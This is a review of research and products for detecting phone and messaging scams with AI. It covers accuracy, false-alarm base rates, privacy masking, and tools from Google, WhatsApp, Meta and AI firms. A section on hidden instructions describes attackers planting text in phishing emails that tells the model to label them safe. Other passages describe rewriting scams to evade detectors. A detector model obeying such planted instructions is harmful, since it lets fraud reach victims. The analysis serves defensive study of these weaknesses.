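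Early detection was measured by the chance that a random scam call scores higher than a random harmless one. On English dialogues read by synthetic voices, that chance was 95% after ten seconds and almost 100% after a minute. Ten seconds is barely enough for a greeting, so the early figure may reflect differences in how the scripts begin. On a much larger Mandarin collection, StreamFraudNet classified 71% of calls correctly. In earlier work, a large audio model that reasoned before answering had reached 84%.

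Transcribing a call first may work better than analysing the audio directly. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.99 on automatic transcripts of 100 calls and 0.96 on the audio. The gap was mainly due to the model's content filters, which blocked calls with swearing, threats or police impersonation, all common in real scams.

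Recognising a scam early is easier than predicting how soon it will reach its final stage. Sun and colleagues tested several models on this prediction, with the alert threshold set to allow false alarms on 10% of turns. On average, the first alerts came only 1.3 to 2.0 turns before the final stage. BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they trained for the task, was best at ranking turns by how close they were to that stage, but its first alerts came only 1.5 turns ahead. Grok 4.1 Fast was worst at ranking the turns but gave the earliest alerts.

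Ma and colleagues built EARS, a classifier that identifies the type of scam from the second-hand accounts customers give a bank's fraud staff. It usually does so within one or two turns of the customer's first mention of evidence, and it was 21 percentage points more accurate than the best language model given only instructions and a few examples.

### Warning for the right reason

A detector can warn someone in time but give the wrong reason. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 300 artificial conversations about renting a home, shown a few messages at a time. At each step, the model could let the conversation continue, recommend a check, warn the renter or stop the conversation. It also had to identify what was wrong: the contact might be an impostor, have no control over the property, offer too little proof, or direct the renter to an unauthorised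 place to pay or send documents.

| Model | Scams with an intervention | Scams with the right reason at first intervention | Harmless conversations with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five models read the same conversations and chose from the same set of responses, so the language model inside a detector can matter more than the design around it. Llama intervened more often in harmless conversations than in scams. Even Claude, the best of the five, had trouble when a real person or firm did not control the property on offer. It intervened in 51 of those 60 cases but gave the right reason in only 16.

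The detector's reason for a warning matters because it determines what the user should check. Suppose a genuine letting agent's messages direct a renter to a criminal's bank account. If the detector wrongly flags the agent's identity, the renter may confirm that the agent is real and then pay the criminal. The last component of the design by Adnan and colleagues writes advice from the recorded evidence, but they haven't yet tested whether its explanations match the clues that led to the verdict.

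### Removing private details before analysis

A system that sends whole conversations to a cloud service could expose medical news, family disputes and account numbers. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) proposes MASK, a kit that removes private details on the user's device before the conversation is sent. The user's chosen tolerance for privacy risk determines how much the kit removes. The researchers tested four methods on transcripts of real Chinese calls, using four cloud models as detectors.

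| What the cloud model receives | Private details removed | F1 across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 0% | 0.96–0.98 |
| Transcript with placeholders | 100% | 0.94–0.98 |
| Short summary | 90% | 0.84–0.88 |
| Counts of selected keywords | 100% | 0.48–0.82 |
| Counts of each type of private detail | 100% | 0.11–0.18 |

Placeholders turn "Priya, is your Northgate account still open?" into "NAME, is your ORGANISATION account still open?" The purpose of the question is still clear, so detection hardly suffers. Counts of keywords or private details lose the order of events and most of the meaning. A small model on the device wrote short summaries, with instructions to leave out personal information. These retained more than the counts did, but recall still fell from 94–96% to 72–78%. A running summary like the one in Adnan and colleagues' system could lose evidence in the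 same way if a weak model wrote it.

The figure of 100% for placeholders may overstate how well they protect privacy, because Wang and colleagues used the same kind of software to find the private details and to count how many remained. A name that the software failed to recognise could be missed both times. Even without names, a transcript may identify someone through other details, such as a rare illness combined with a recent divorce.

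Placeholders also remove the company names, links and phone numbers that a verification step needs. A system that used both placeholders and verification would have to check the contact details on the device first, then send only the result and the masked text.

Running the whole detector on the phone would avoid sending the conversation anywhere, but the small models that Wang and colleagues tried did poorly. Gemma 3 4B caught 98% of the scams, but 43% of its alarms were false. Qwen3 4B caught every scam when it reasoned before answering, but 30% of its alarms were false, and it caught only half the scams when it answered directly.

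Adnan and colleagues chose open models so that an organisation could run the system on its own servers and keep the conversations there. Only company names and contact details would go to an outside search service. In their tests, though, the main model ran on a commercial cloud service. It has 671 billion parameters, which makes it far too large to run on a phone.

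## Would these detectors work outside the laboratory?

When Adnan and colleagues tested their system on ConScamBench-278, about 97% of its alarms were for real scams. That figure depends on how common scams are, and they made up 128 of the 278 test conversations. On an ordinary phone, nearly every conversation is harmless, so a larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

Suppose a messaging service runs the same detector on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are scams. At a recall of 98.4%, it catches about 98 of them. At a false-positive rate of 2.7%, it also flags about 2,700 of the 99,900 harmless conversations:

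precision = (0.984 × 100) / (0.984 × 100 + 0.027 × 99,900) ≈ 98 / 2,796 ≈ 3.5%

Only about one warning in 28 is for an actual scam. Over five years, someone who has 200 conversations a year would get about 27 false warnings and one correct one.

Better recall would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 100 scams would still have a precision of 3.6%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about 98 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

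The rate of one scam in 1,000 conversations is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. This table gives the share of alarms that would be real at other rates, with recall fixed at 98.4%:

| False-positive rate | 1 scam in 100 | 1 scam in 1,000 | 1 scam in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 2.7% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

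The 2.7% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from 4 false alarms in 150 harmless conversations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 6.7%, so precision could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9% if one conversation in 1,000 is a scam. A test of this size also couldn't establish a rate as low as 0.1%. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in 150 conversations might have a true rate of about 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

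### Checking fewer conversations

A service can improve precision by checking only conversations with unknown contacts. Suppose these make up 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations and include 95 of the 100 scams. The detector catches about 93 scams and raises about 267 false alarms, so 26% of its alarms are real. It misses the other five scams, which come from known contacts, such as a friend whose account a criminal has taken over. The service also has to decide when a contact stops being unknown. For example, Joan might have saved Mark's number in the first week, five weeks before he asked for £15,000.

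The 26% figure depends on the detector being as accurate on conversations with strangers as on other conversations. If the detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless conversations with strangers, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

Another option is to require a second signal before warning anyone, such as a payment to an account the user has never paid before. Suppose such a payment occurs in 80% of scams and 5% of harmless conversations. Across all 100,000 conversations, requiring both signals would catch about 79 scams and produce about 135 false alarms, so 37% of the alarms would be real. If the service also checks only conversations with unknown contacts, it would catch about 75 scams with 13 false alarms, and 85% of the alarms would be real.

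These figures assume that the two signals are independent in harmless conversations, which may not be true. A chat about lending a cousin money, for example, is more likely than most to set off the detector and also more likely to lead to a new payment. If 30% of the wrongly flagged conversations involved a new payment, precision across all 100,000 conversations would be about 9% instead of 37%. Waiting for a second signal also delays the warning, in this case until the victim is about to pay.

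### What the test conversations leave out

A measured false-positive rate applies only to harmless conversations like those in the test. Of the 150 harmless conversations in ConScamBench-278, 135 came from four research collections, which contain everyday English dialogues, tourist bookings, chats about emotional experiences and a bargaining game. Few of these resemble a message from an unknown number. Adnan and colleagues wrote the other 15 to look suspicious.

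The team attributes all four false alarms to harmless conversations written to look like scams. If so, the detector flagged 4 of the 15 scam-like conversations (27%) and none of the 135 everyday ones. With only 15 cases, the true rate for scam-like conversations could be anywhere from 11% to 52%. The overall false alarm rate of 2.7% averages the two groups, so it would be higher on a service where more of the harmless conversations looked suspicious.

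The team's extra test of 76 harmless conversations that begin like scams puts the false-alarm rate for such conversations at 6.6%, which is a better estimate. Adnan and colleagues call this a realistic upper bound for real use, but the test is too small to support that, as its confidence interval reaches 14.5%. The team also wrote all 76 conversations, and they contain no links, phone numbers, email addresses or imitated brand names, whereas messages from real recruiters and banks often do.

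None of the eight categories in that test covers genuine dating, and LoveFraud02 contains only scams. The system's perfect recall on LoveFraud02 could therefore mean that it distinguishes fraudsters from sincere daters, or only that it flags any affectionate stranger.

The scams are not a random sample either, because most of those in ConScamBench-278 come from public sources that contain only conversations somebody recognised as fraudulent. The most convincing scams are probably underrepresented, so recall could be lower in practice.

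A detector can also do well in a test by picking up differences unrelated to fraud, such as conversation length. In ConScamBench-278, the median scam has 14 turns and the median harmless conversation has 8. Adnan and colleagues checked whether this explained their results by comparing conversations of similar length. Among those with at most eight turns, the system still caught 96.3% of scams and flagged 3.2% of harmless conversations, so length can't be the main explanation.

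Length was more informative in the synthetic English calls used to test StreamFraudNet, the detector that works directly from sound. As a control, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose only input was the length of each call. Its results varied widely between training runs, but the averaged scores from three runs ranked a random scam call above a random harmless one 86% of the time. StreamFraudNet did much better, and its early scores can't depend on length, because ten seconds into any call it has received the same amount of audio. Still, scripts that differ so much in length may differ in other superficial ways. StreamFraudNet's accuracy was 97% on these calls and 71% on the Mandarin collection.

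Some collections contain only synthetic scams. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, present 3,201 English dialogues between a scammer and an older victim. ("Smishing" is phishing by text message, although these dialogues imitate phone calls.) They first tried Anthropic's Claude, which did not play the scammer convincingly, then switched to Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model that they ran on their own computer.

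A rule-based program labelled each dialogue by how the victim responded. The researchers audited the labels and found that 49.8% were wrong. For example, the program counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as compliance, and it treated the word "scam" as a sign that the victim had detected the fraud, even when the victim kept cooperating. A second program corrected the labels. The researchers checked 28 of the dialogues by hand and agreed with the corrected labels in over 90% of cases.

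The collection contains no harmless conversations, so its tests measure how well a classifier can identify the victim's response, not whether it can recognise a scam. The best classifier did this correctly 72.5% of the time. A developer could add harmless chats from another source, but a classifier trained on the mixture might learn to recognise Qwen's writing style instead of fraud.

### When scammers rewrite their messages

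The conversations in these tests were not written to evade the detector being tested. In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of evasion by having GPT-4 rewrite scam messages in a neutral, professional tone without the usual warning signs. They then gave three language models a few labelled examples of ordinary scams and asked them to classify both the original and the rewritten messages.

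| Model | Recall, original scams | Recall, rewritten scams | Recall, rewritten scams, with rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 70% | 73% |

Recall fell by 13 to 15 percentage points, and replacing the examples with rewritten scams recovered part of the loss. For Llama, the new examples also increased false alarms and reduced accuracy from 62% to 59%. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

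Some of the loss came from removing evidence rather than disguising it, because the rewriting rules included taking out payment instructions and unusual requests for information. A loan advertisement without these may differ little from a genuine one.

In a later test, reported in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) took 189 phishing emails that three newer models had nearly always caught and had GPT-4o improve the grammar and tone while preserving every request. GPT-4o then missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3's perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy because, in another part of the study, it also flagged 24% of legitimate English emails. Detection fell less than in the 2024 test, perhaps because the models were better, because the requests remained, or both.

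Developers can also prepare a detector for rewritten messages by including such messages in its training data, which is called adversarial training. Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scam Shield*, a follow-up to their 2024 test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the models they had tested earlier, on 20,000 messages divided equally among ordinary scams, rewritten scams and harmless messages. They then combined it with four simpler classifiers. If all four agree, the system accepts their classification. Otherwise, it uses Llama's.

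| Version, tested on rewritten scams | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with a few examples, no extra training | 59% | 51% | 73% |
| Llama after adversarial training | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Trained Llama with voting | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Voting also cut the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds on a laptop, because the simple classifiers settled many cases without Llama. It helped least with romance scams, which most resemble Joan's case and often don't mention money. The combined system caught only 73% of them, compared with 97% of finance scams.

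The gains from adversarial training are large, but the test probably makes them look more general than they are. The training and test messages came partly from the same sources, and the researchers rewrote them using almost the same instructions. One of the four simple classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, labels a message by finding the most similar ones in the training data. By itself it was 86% accurate, almost as good as the trained Llama. This suggests that many test messages had close counterparts in the training data, which a new kind of scam would not have.

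The scammers in these experiments also got only one attempt at each message. A real scammer with access to the detector could keep rewriting a message until it passed. A recall of 85% implies that each rewrite has a 15% chance of getting through. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one of ten rewrites would pass is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Rewrites of the same message are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the scammer needs only one version that works and can send it to many people.

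This is a particular problem for a detector that runs on a phone, because the scammer can install it on another phone and test drafts in private. An online service can limit how many messages each account may check. A conversation-level detector is harder to beat by testing drafts, because the scammer has to get past it at every check and can't fully predict the victim's replies. None of these studies measured how much harder it is. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), which combines a scam detector with automated replies to the scammer, leaves the simulation of adaptive attackers to future work.

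### Instructions hidden in the text

Detectors built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which older classifiers are not. The model receives both its own instructions and the suspicious message as text, so it may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the message, such as one to label the message safe.

Hasan and colleagues added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. The share classified as safe was 4.2% for GPT-4o, 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12.3% for Grok-3. These figures overstate the instruction's effect because they include emails that the models would have missed without it.

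The researchers also added six kinds of hidden instruction to the 189 rewritten emails. Claude missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails without these instructions and 2.9% with them. GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, while Grok-3's rose from zero to 1.6%. For Claude and GPT-4o, the clumsy instructions apparently served as a further sign of phishing. The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but no success rate in its results exceeds 12.7%.

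These were fixed instructions in single emails, and an attacker who refined them against a particular detector might succeed more often. A detector that keeps a running summary might also be exposed for longer, because a hidden instruction that influenced the summary could affect every later verdict. Developers can reduce the risk by clearly marking the message as material to analyse and having separate software check the links and contact details.

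### Other languages and imperfect transcripts

False alarms can become much more common when a detector works in another language. Hasan and colleagues translated 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and measured how many of the legitimate ones each model flagged:

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
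| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Claude had by far the fewest false alarms in English but more than GPT-4o in every other language, so English results are a poor guide to choosing a model for other languages. The test included only nine phishing emails, too few to tell whether recall changed. Machine translation may also have made ordinary emails sound slightly odd, which a model could mistake for phishing. Emails originally written in Bangla or Hindi might cause fewer false alarms.

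Errors in speech recognition seem to matter less. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* compares automatic transcripts of 100 calls with versions that a fluent speaker had corrected. Across seven models, the average F1 was 0.992 for the uncorrected transcripts and 0.995 for the corrected ones. However, all the calls came from YouTube, and half were scams, mostly easy to recognise from a complete transcript. A live detector has to work from unfinished sentences, often over a worse line, and a misheard word could matter more before the rest of the call makes the context clear.

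### Early enough to prevent a loss

Tests of live detection mostly count turns or seconds from the start of a conversation, but what matters to the victim is how much time remains before the payment. Vo and colleagues couldn't measure how long StreamFraudNet takes to react once the fraud begins, because nobody had marked that point in the recordings. LoveFraud02 has a similar limitation. An alarm at turn 6 of a conversation with hundreds of turns is clearly early, but the turn count doesn't show how many days the victim would have had left to act.

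Detectors also raise more false alarms when they judge a call early. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on artificial calls, and the precision and recall they report imply that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones when it had to give a verdict after every turn, about a quarter when it could also answer "uncertain", and almost none when it read the whole call afterwards. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary calls, which contain fewer suspicious words.

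Even a correct, early alarm prevents a loss only if the victim acts on it. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make this argument about detectors of AI-generated voices and video in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, and it also applies to scam detectors. They propose testing detectors on whole scenarios, each with a decision point at which the victim could carry out the scammer's request. A detector gets credit for a scenario only if the victim doesn't comply, so a correct alarm after the payment counts as a failure.

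Ho and colleagues call the share of attacks stopped in this way the attack prevention rate. They pair it with the benign pass-through rate, the share of harmless interactions that proceed without unnecessary interference. A system that interrupted every conversation might score very well on the first measure but would score zero on the second. They also propose reporting how early a system intervenes and what its precision would be at a stated scam rate.

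The attack prevention rate can be far below recall. Suppose a detector catches 98% of scams, warns the victim in time in 80% of those cases, and persuades 60% of the people it warns in time. It prevents 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 47%, of potential losses. The 80% and 60% are invented, and tests on stored conversations can't measure the real rates.

No published field trial appears to have measured how much money a conversation-level detector saves. Adnan and colleagues ran their detector in a simulator where someone enters both sides' messages. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes closer to real use, with a controlled experiment on live warnings during a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, but the participants' savings were not at stake. *AI-in-the-Loop* leaves large-scale deployment to future work.

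A convincing trial would give the detector to a random half of a large group of users, then compare losses and false alarms between the two halves. The group would have to be large because few people lose money to a scam in a given year. If one user in 1,000 did, and the detector halved that number, the trial would need about 47,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the money saved would take even more people, because a few very large losses can dominate the total. A university team would struggle to recruit that many, but a phone maker, messaging company or bank already has enough users.

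## What can phones, messaging apps and AI providers monitor?

Phone makers and messaging companies have released scam detectors without publishing a trial of that kind. Google has built one into its apps for texts and calls, and in December 2026 Meta began releasing another in WhatsApp, which it owns. AI companies, whose models help scammers write their messages, also look for fraud among their own users. Each has access to a different part of a scam like Joan's:

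| | What it has access to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's phone | Both sides of her conversation with Mark, in every app she uses | Mark's conversations with other targets |
| The operator of an encrypted chat app | When Mark's account opened, how many strangers it contacts and who has complained about it | The text of the messages, unless someone reports them |
| The company behind the AI model | Whatever Mark's team types or pastes into the model, sometimes including Joan's replies | Anything the team writes without the model |

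The phone's advantage is smaller in practice because the detectors run inside separate apps. Google's text detector works in Google Messages, and Meta's works in WhatsApp. If Joan moves from Google Messages to WhatsApp, Meta's detector has no record of the wrong-number text.

### Google's Scam Detection

Google launched Scam Detection in 2025 for conversational scams. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, ordinary spam protection works mainly before a conversation starts and is less effective against scams that turn dangerous partway through. For texts, the detector keeps checking after the first message. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender.

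The detector analyses phone conversations as they happen. If a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning. Newer Pixels (Google's own phones) use Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the phone, while older ones use simpler models.

Both versions analyse the conversation on the user's own phone, without sending it to a company. Google says the phone keeps no recording or transcript of a call. But if a user reports a text conversation, Google and the phone company receive the sender's details and the recent messages.

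Scam Detection never checks conversations with saved contacts, so Joan could end her own protection just by saving Mark's number.

Google's Scam Detection is on by default for texts but off for calls. Google justifies the difference by saying that call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which the phone stores anyway. When a user turns on Scam Detection for calls, the phone beeps at the start and every few minutes afterwards so that everyone on the line knows it is active. This is fair to honest callers, but it also alerts scammers. A fake bank official might hang up or tell the victim to turn the feature off from the call menu as a "security step".

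By 2026 the text version had reached more than 20 countries, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. The call version was available on Pixels in 12 countries and was expanding to other makers' phones, starting with Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US. Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, also lists Singapore but still limits the feature to Pixels. On the latest high-end phones in the US, Canada and the UK, a Gemini model now also checks texts for the gradual manipulation typical of fake job offers and romance-baiting.

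Google has published little evidence of how well Scam Detection works. It gives no recall or false-positive rate, and its help page warns that the call version is "not 100% accurate". Its most prominent figure is that Android protects people from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total covers everything Android blocked outright and every warning about possible spam, so Scam Detection may account for only a small part of it. The figure also doesn't show how many of the suspected calls and messages were actually malicious.

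Google also cites its own research and a survey of early users of the call version, but gives no numbers. Leviathan Security Group, a cybersecurity firm, ranked Android phones first for fraud protection in an evaluation that Google paid for. The evaluation covered only features that are on by default, so it presumably excluded Scam Detection for calls. In the clearest individual case, a Californian IT worker was talking to a fake bank official when the warning appeared, and he hung up and checked his banking app. His case shows that a warning can work, but Google chose the example, and it can't show how often people ignore warnings.

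### WhatsApp's Scam Alert

WhatsApp's detector works in one of the places where scammers take people after first contact. Scams on WhatsApp often begin on another platform before the scammer moves the victim into a private chat, according to Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026).

Meta (2026) described Scam Alert in an engineering post on 12 August, at the start of a limited test. The feature is off until the user turns it on. WhatsApp then downloads a model to the phone, where it classifies incoming messages from people who aren't saved contacts. Meta trained the model on scam conversations reported by users, and the model responds to both the wording and the structure of a conversation. Meta doesn't specify how many earlier messages the model uses, so it is unclear whether the model could combine weak evidence over several weeks.

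If the model classifies a message as a likely scam, the user sees a warning, hidden from the sender, and can block the sender, report the chat or carry on. The version released in December also pauses the chat and shows where the sender seems to be writing from and which groups the two people share (Williams, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams*). The release began in countries where English is widely spoken, and Meta plans to add more languages in 2027.

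A user can also mark a chat as trusted, after which Scam Alert never flags it again. This prevents repeated false alarms but helps a patient scammer. By the time Joan moves to WhatsApp, she has been chatting with Mark for days and thinks she knows him. If a warning appears, she may well mark the chat as trusted, and Scam Alert would then not flag the trading app in week five or the £15,000 in week six. WhatsApp could make the trusted status expire, or resume checking when a link or a request for money appears, though either change would interrupt more harmless chats.

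Scam Alert also misses a scammer who has taken over a friend's account, because the messages come from a saved contact. This omission is serious for quick requests such as an emergency loan, because a scammer using a friend's account doesn't need weeks to build trust. Notebookcheck says the most dangerous scams lie in this group, which is probably an overstatement because the investment frauds with the largest losses often start with a stranger.

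KBY Technologies' *WhatsApp Scam Alert Is Rolling Out* points out that Meta has published no accuracy figures or detection rates. Readers therefore have only Meta's word for the claim in its engineering post that on-device classification is accurate.

### Privacy and encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation hold the keys to its messages, so WhatsApp's servers carry encrypted text that Meta can't read. The recipient's phone decrypts each message to display it, and Scam Alert then classifies the text on the phone. No copy leaves the phone unless the user sends one.

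One remaining privacy objection is that someone could change a model that reads private messages to find scams so that it looks for political opinions instead. In response, Meta publishes its model's weights so that outside researchers can test what it flags. Such tests would probably expose a model that flagged political messages in general, but they could miss one that flagged a single rare phrase, because a neural network's weights are hard to interpret.

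A government might also order Meta to send a special model to one person. To make this difficult, Meta records a hash of every model in a public ledger whose entries can't be changed or deleted. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each entry with a key that Meta doesn't hold. The user's phone requests the model through a relay that hides its network address, so the server can't tell who is asking. The phone then checks Cloudflare's signature, the ledger entry and the hash of each file, and loads the model only if they all match. When Meta tests several versions, each phone picks its own group at random.

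These checks run inside an app that Meta also writes, so users still have to trust that the app behaves as Meta describes. Researchers can examine the released app, and Meta gave some of them early access through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find flaws. Google's announcements about Scam Detection mention no comparable public record, so outsiders have less to check.

Statistics about the feature could leak information too, since even a count of warnings might reveal that a particular person was talking to a scammer. In Meta's design, each phone sends only totals, such as the number of warnings in a day, to a sealed environment on a server that Meta's own engineers can't read. Software there combines the totals from many phones, suppresses any result with too few contributors and adds random noise before Meta receives it. The noise provides differential privacy, which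 has an exact definition:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that produces the statistics, D and D′ are any two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution, and S is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. With ε = 0.1, for example, including Joan's data could make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. In its post, Meta doesn't give the values it uses but promises that users will be able to look them up in the app.

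The sender of a message has no say in this monitoring. When a user marks a chat as trusted, WhatsApp offers to collect the last five messages received, all written by the other person. If the chat deserves that trust, the other person is harmless and has more reason to object than a scammer would. Google at least notifies the other person on a call with a beep.

Strong privacy protection also makes Scam Alert harder to evaluate. Meta plans to judge the false-alarm rate by counting how many users trust the sender after a warning and how many block or report. Suppose the feature raises 1,000 warnings, 400 of them about real scams. If 100 of those 400 users trust their scammer, and 200 of the other 600 block a harmless stranger, Meta counts 500 trusted chats and 500 blocked ones. It would then estimate the precision at 50%, when it is really 40%. The counts also exclude scams that the model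 missed, so Meta can't calculate recall from them.

Publishing the weights also helps scammers, who can use them to test drafts in private. This is easier than experimenting with a detector on a spare phone. Meta can respond by sending out a new model without updating the whole app, but scammers can download that one too.

Meta's other chat app, Messenger, asks users whether they want to submit recent messages for AI review when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a fake job offer (Meta, 2026). The messages leave the private chat only if the user agrees, and Meta can then review them with a much larger model than a phone could run. The small models tested by Wang and colleagues raised many false alarms, so a larger model might be more accurate.

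### Signals that don't require reading messages

A messaging company can find many scammers without reading what they write. Even on an encrypted app, the company can record when an account opened, how often it writes to people who don't have its number saved, how many of them answer, and how many block or report it. A wrong-number text looks innocent to each recipient, but the company can tell that the same account has sent hundreds of first messages that week.

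A messaging service's operator can learn more from a combination of signals than from the number of messages alone. For example, a new account might write to 400 strangers in its first three days, with 20 replying and 8 reporting it. Wrong numbers are unlikely to explain that many messages. A new delivery firm might contact as many people, but most of them would be expecting the message, so more would reply and fewer would complain.

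The scammer could avoid this check by using 40 accounts, each writing to 10 people. The operator must then look for links between the accounts, such as a shared device or network address, registration within the same hour, or the same profile photo. If users report two of the accounts, the operator can follow those links to the other 38. Links can also implicate innocent people, since students in one dormitory may share a network address and a family may share a phone.

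These signals are more useful in the Hook, the first stage of romance-baiting, than in later stages. In the Hook stage, an operator has to contact many people, which leaves a pattern. Once Mark and Joan are writing to each other every day, his account looks much like any friend's.

Some apps show the signals to users and let them decide what to do. Meta says Facebook has been testing alerts about friend requests from accounts that share few friends with the user or list a different country as their location. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp now pauses before you message unknown numbers* reports that WhatsApp displays the country where a stranger's number is registered, and any shared groups, before the user opens a chat. A scammer can get around the country check by renting a local number.

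WhatsApp also warns users about suspicious attempts to link their account to another device, a common way to hijack accounts. Preventing hijacks is especially useful because Scam Detection and Scam Alert skip saved contacts, so they would miss a scammer using a contact's hijacked account.

Meta has published large figures for the accounts and advertisements it has removed:

| When | What Meta removed or disabled | Number |
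|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Scam advertisements | Over 159 million |
| 2025 | Facebook and Instagram accounts associated with scam centres | 10.9 million |
| First half of 2025 | WhatsApp accounts linked to scam networks | Over 6.8 million |
| December 2025 | Accounts and pages, in a joint operation | 59,000 |
| Announced March 2026 | Accounts linked to scam centres, in a second joint operation | Over 150,000 |

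iGeeksBlog's *WhatsApp Rolls Out New Tools to Spot Scam Messages* gives the WhatsApp figure, and The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook* gives the December figure. All five figures originally come from Meta. The second joint operation, with the Royal Thai Police, also led to 21 arrests.

The totals show that scammers use Meta's services on an enormous scale, but they don't measure how much fraud the removals prevented. Meta doesn't report how many scam accounts remained, how long the removed ones had been active or how many soon came back under new names. Meta says it took down 92% of the 159 million advertisements before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta removed, so it would be the same however many others Meta missed.

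Replacing a lost account often costs a scam operation little. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers often set up dating and social media profiles with bought identity documents for $70 to $100 each. The average loss in an investment fraud complaint to the FBI in 2025, about $118,500, would pay for more than 1,000 of these profiles. The interruption to conversations with targets may hurt the operation more. After WhatsApp shut down one group's investment chats, the group told its targets that a competitor had made a false report, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025).

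Advertisers are easier to check because they pay Meta and have to give it some information about themselves. Meta wants advertisers with verified identities to account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. This could reduce scams that start with an advertisement but would do little about those that start with a text from a stranger.

### What AI companies can find out

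An AI company can examine what its users write, because its model has to process the text in readable form. Anthropic screens users' requests with classifiers, which can also check the answers from its model, Claude, before or after users receive them. Other software summarises large numbers of conversations, which helps investigators find patterns that no single request would reveal. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also follow up leads from partners and public sources, try to identify who is responsible and ban the accounts.

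Scammers sometimes expose themselves more through their office work than through their messages to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, in which a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others used it to write daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the amount the group hoped to extract in the final payment. These reports are much clearer evidence of a scam than a request to translate a compliment, which could come from anyone, and neither the victim's phone nor the messaging platform would have had access to them.

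The same network had automated more of its work than insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. Its paid advertisements promoted a fake dating service to Indonesian men and linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where human operators and automated replies continued the conversation. Software therefore handled some of the early trust-building, but people still ran the stage where most of the money changed hands. In that stage, a "mentor" pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks, using messages that ChatGPT had written or translated.

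OpenAI believes the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify it. The scammers may have exaggerated their results to impress a manager, or may have earned more through accounts that OpenAI never found.

A messaging company and an AI company can sometimes find more together than separately. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which combined romance, investment, gambling and fake police schemes. OpenAI began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities. WhatsApp could have detected the suspicious accounts without being able to read their messages. OpenAI could read the drafts and forged documents, but without the tip might not have known which accounts to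 investigate.

Such sharing matters because a single scam can involve several companies. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) describes a case in which scammers used ChatGPT to write the first text, which included a link to a WhatsApp chat. They then moved the target to Telegram and set a first task of liking videos on TikTok. They showed the target imaginary earnings before asking for a deposit in cryptocurrency.

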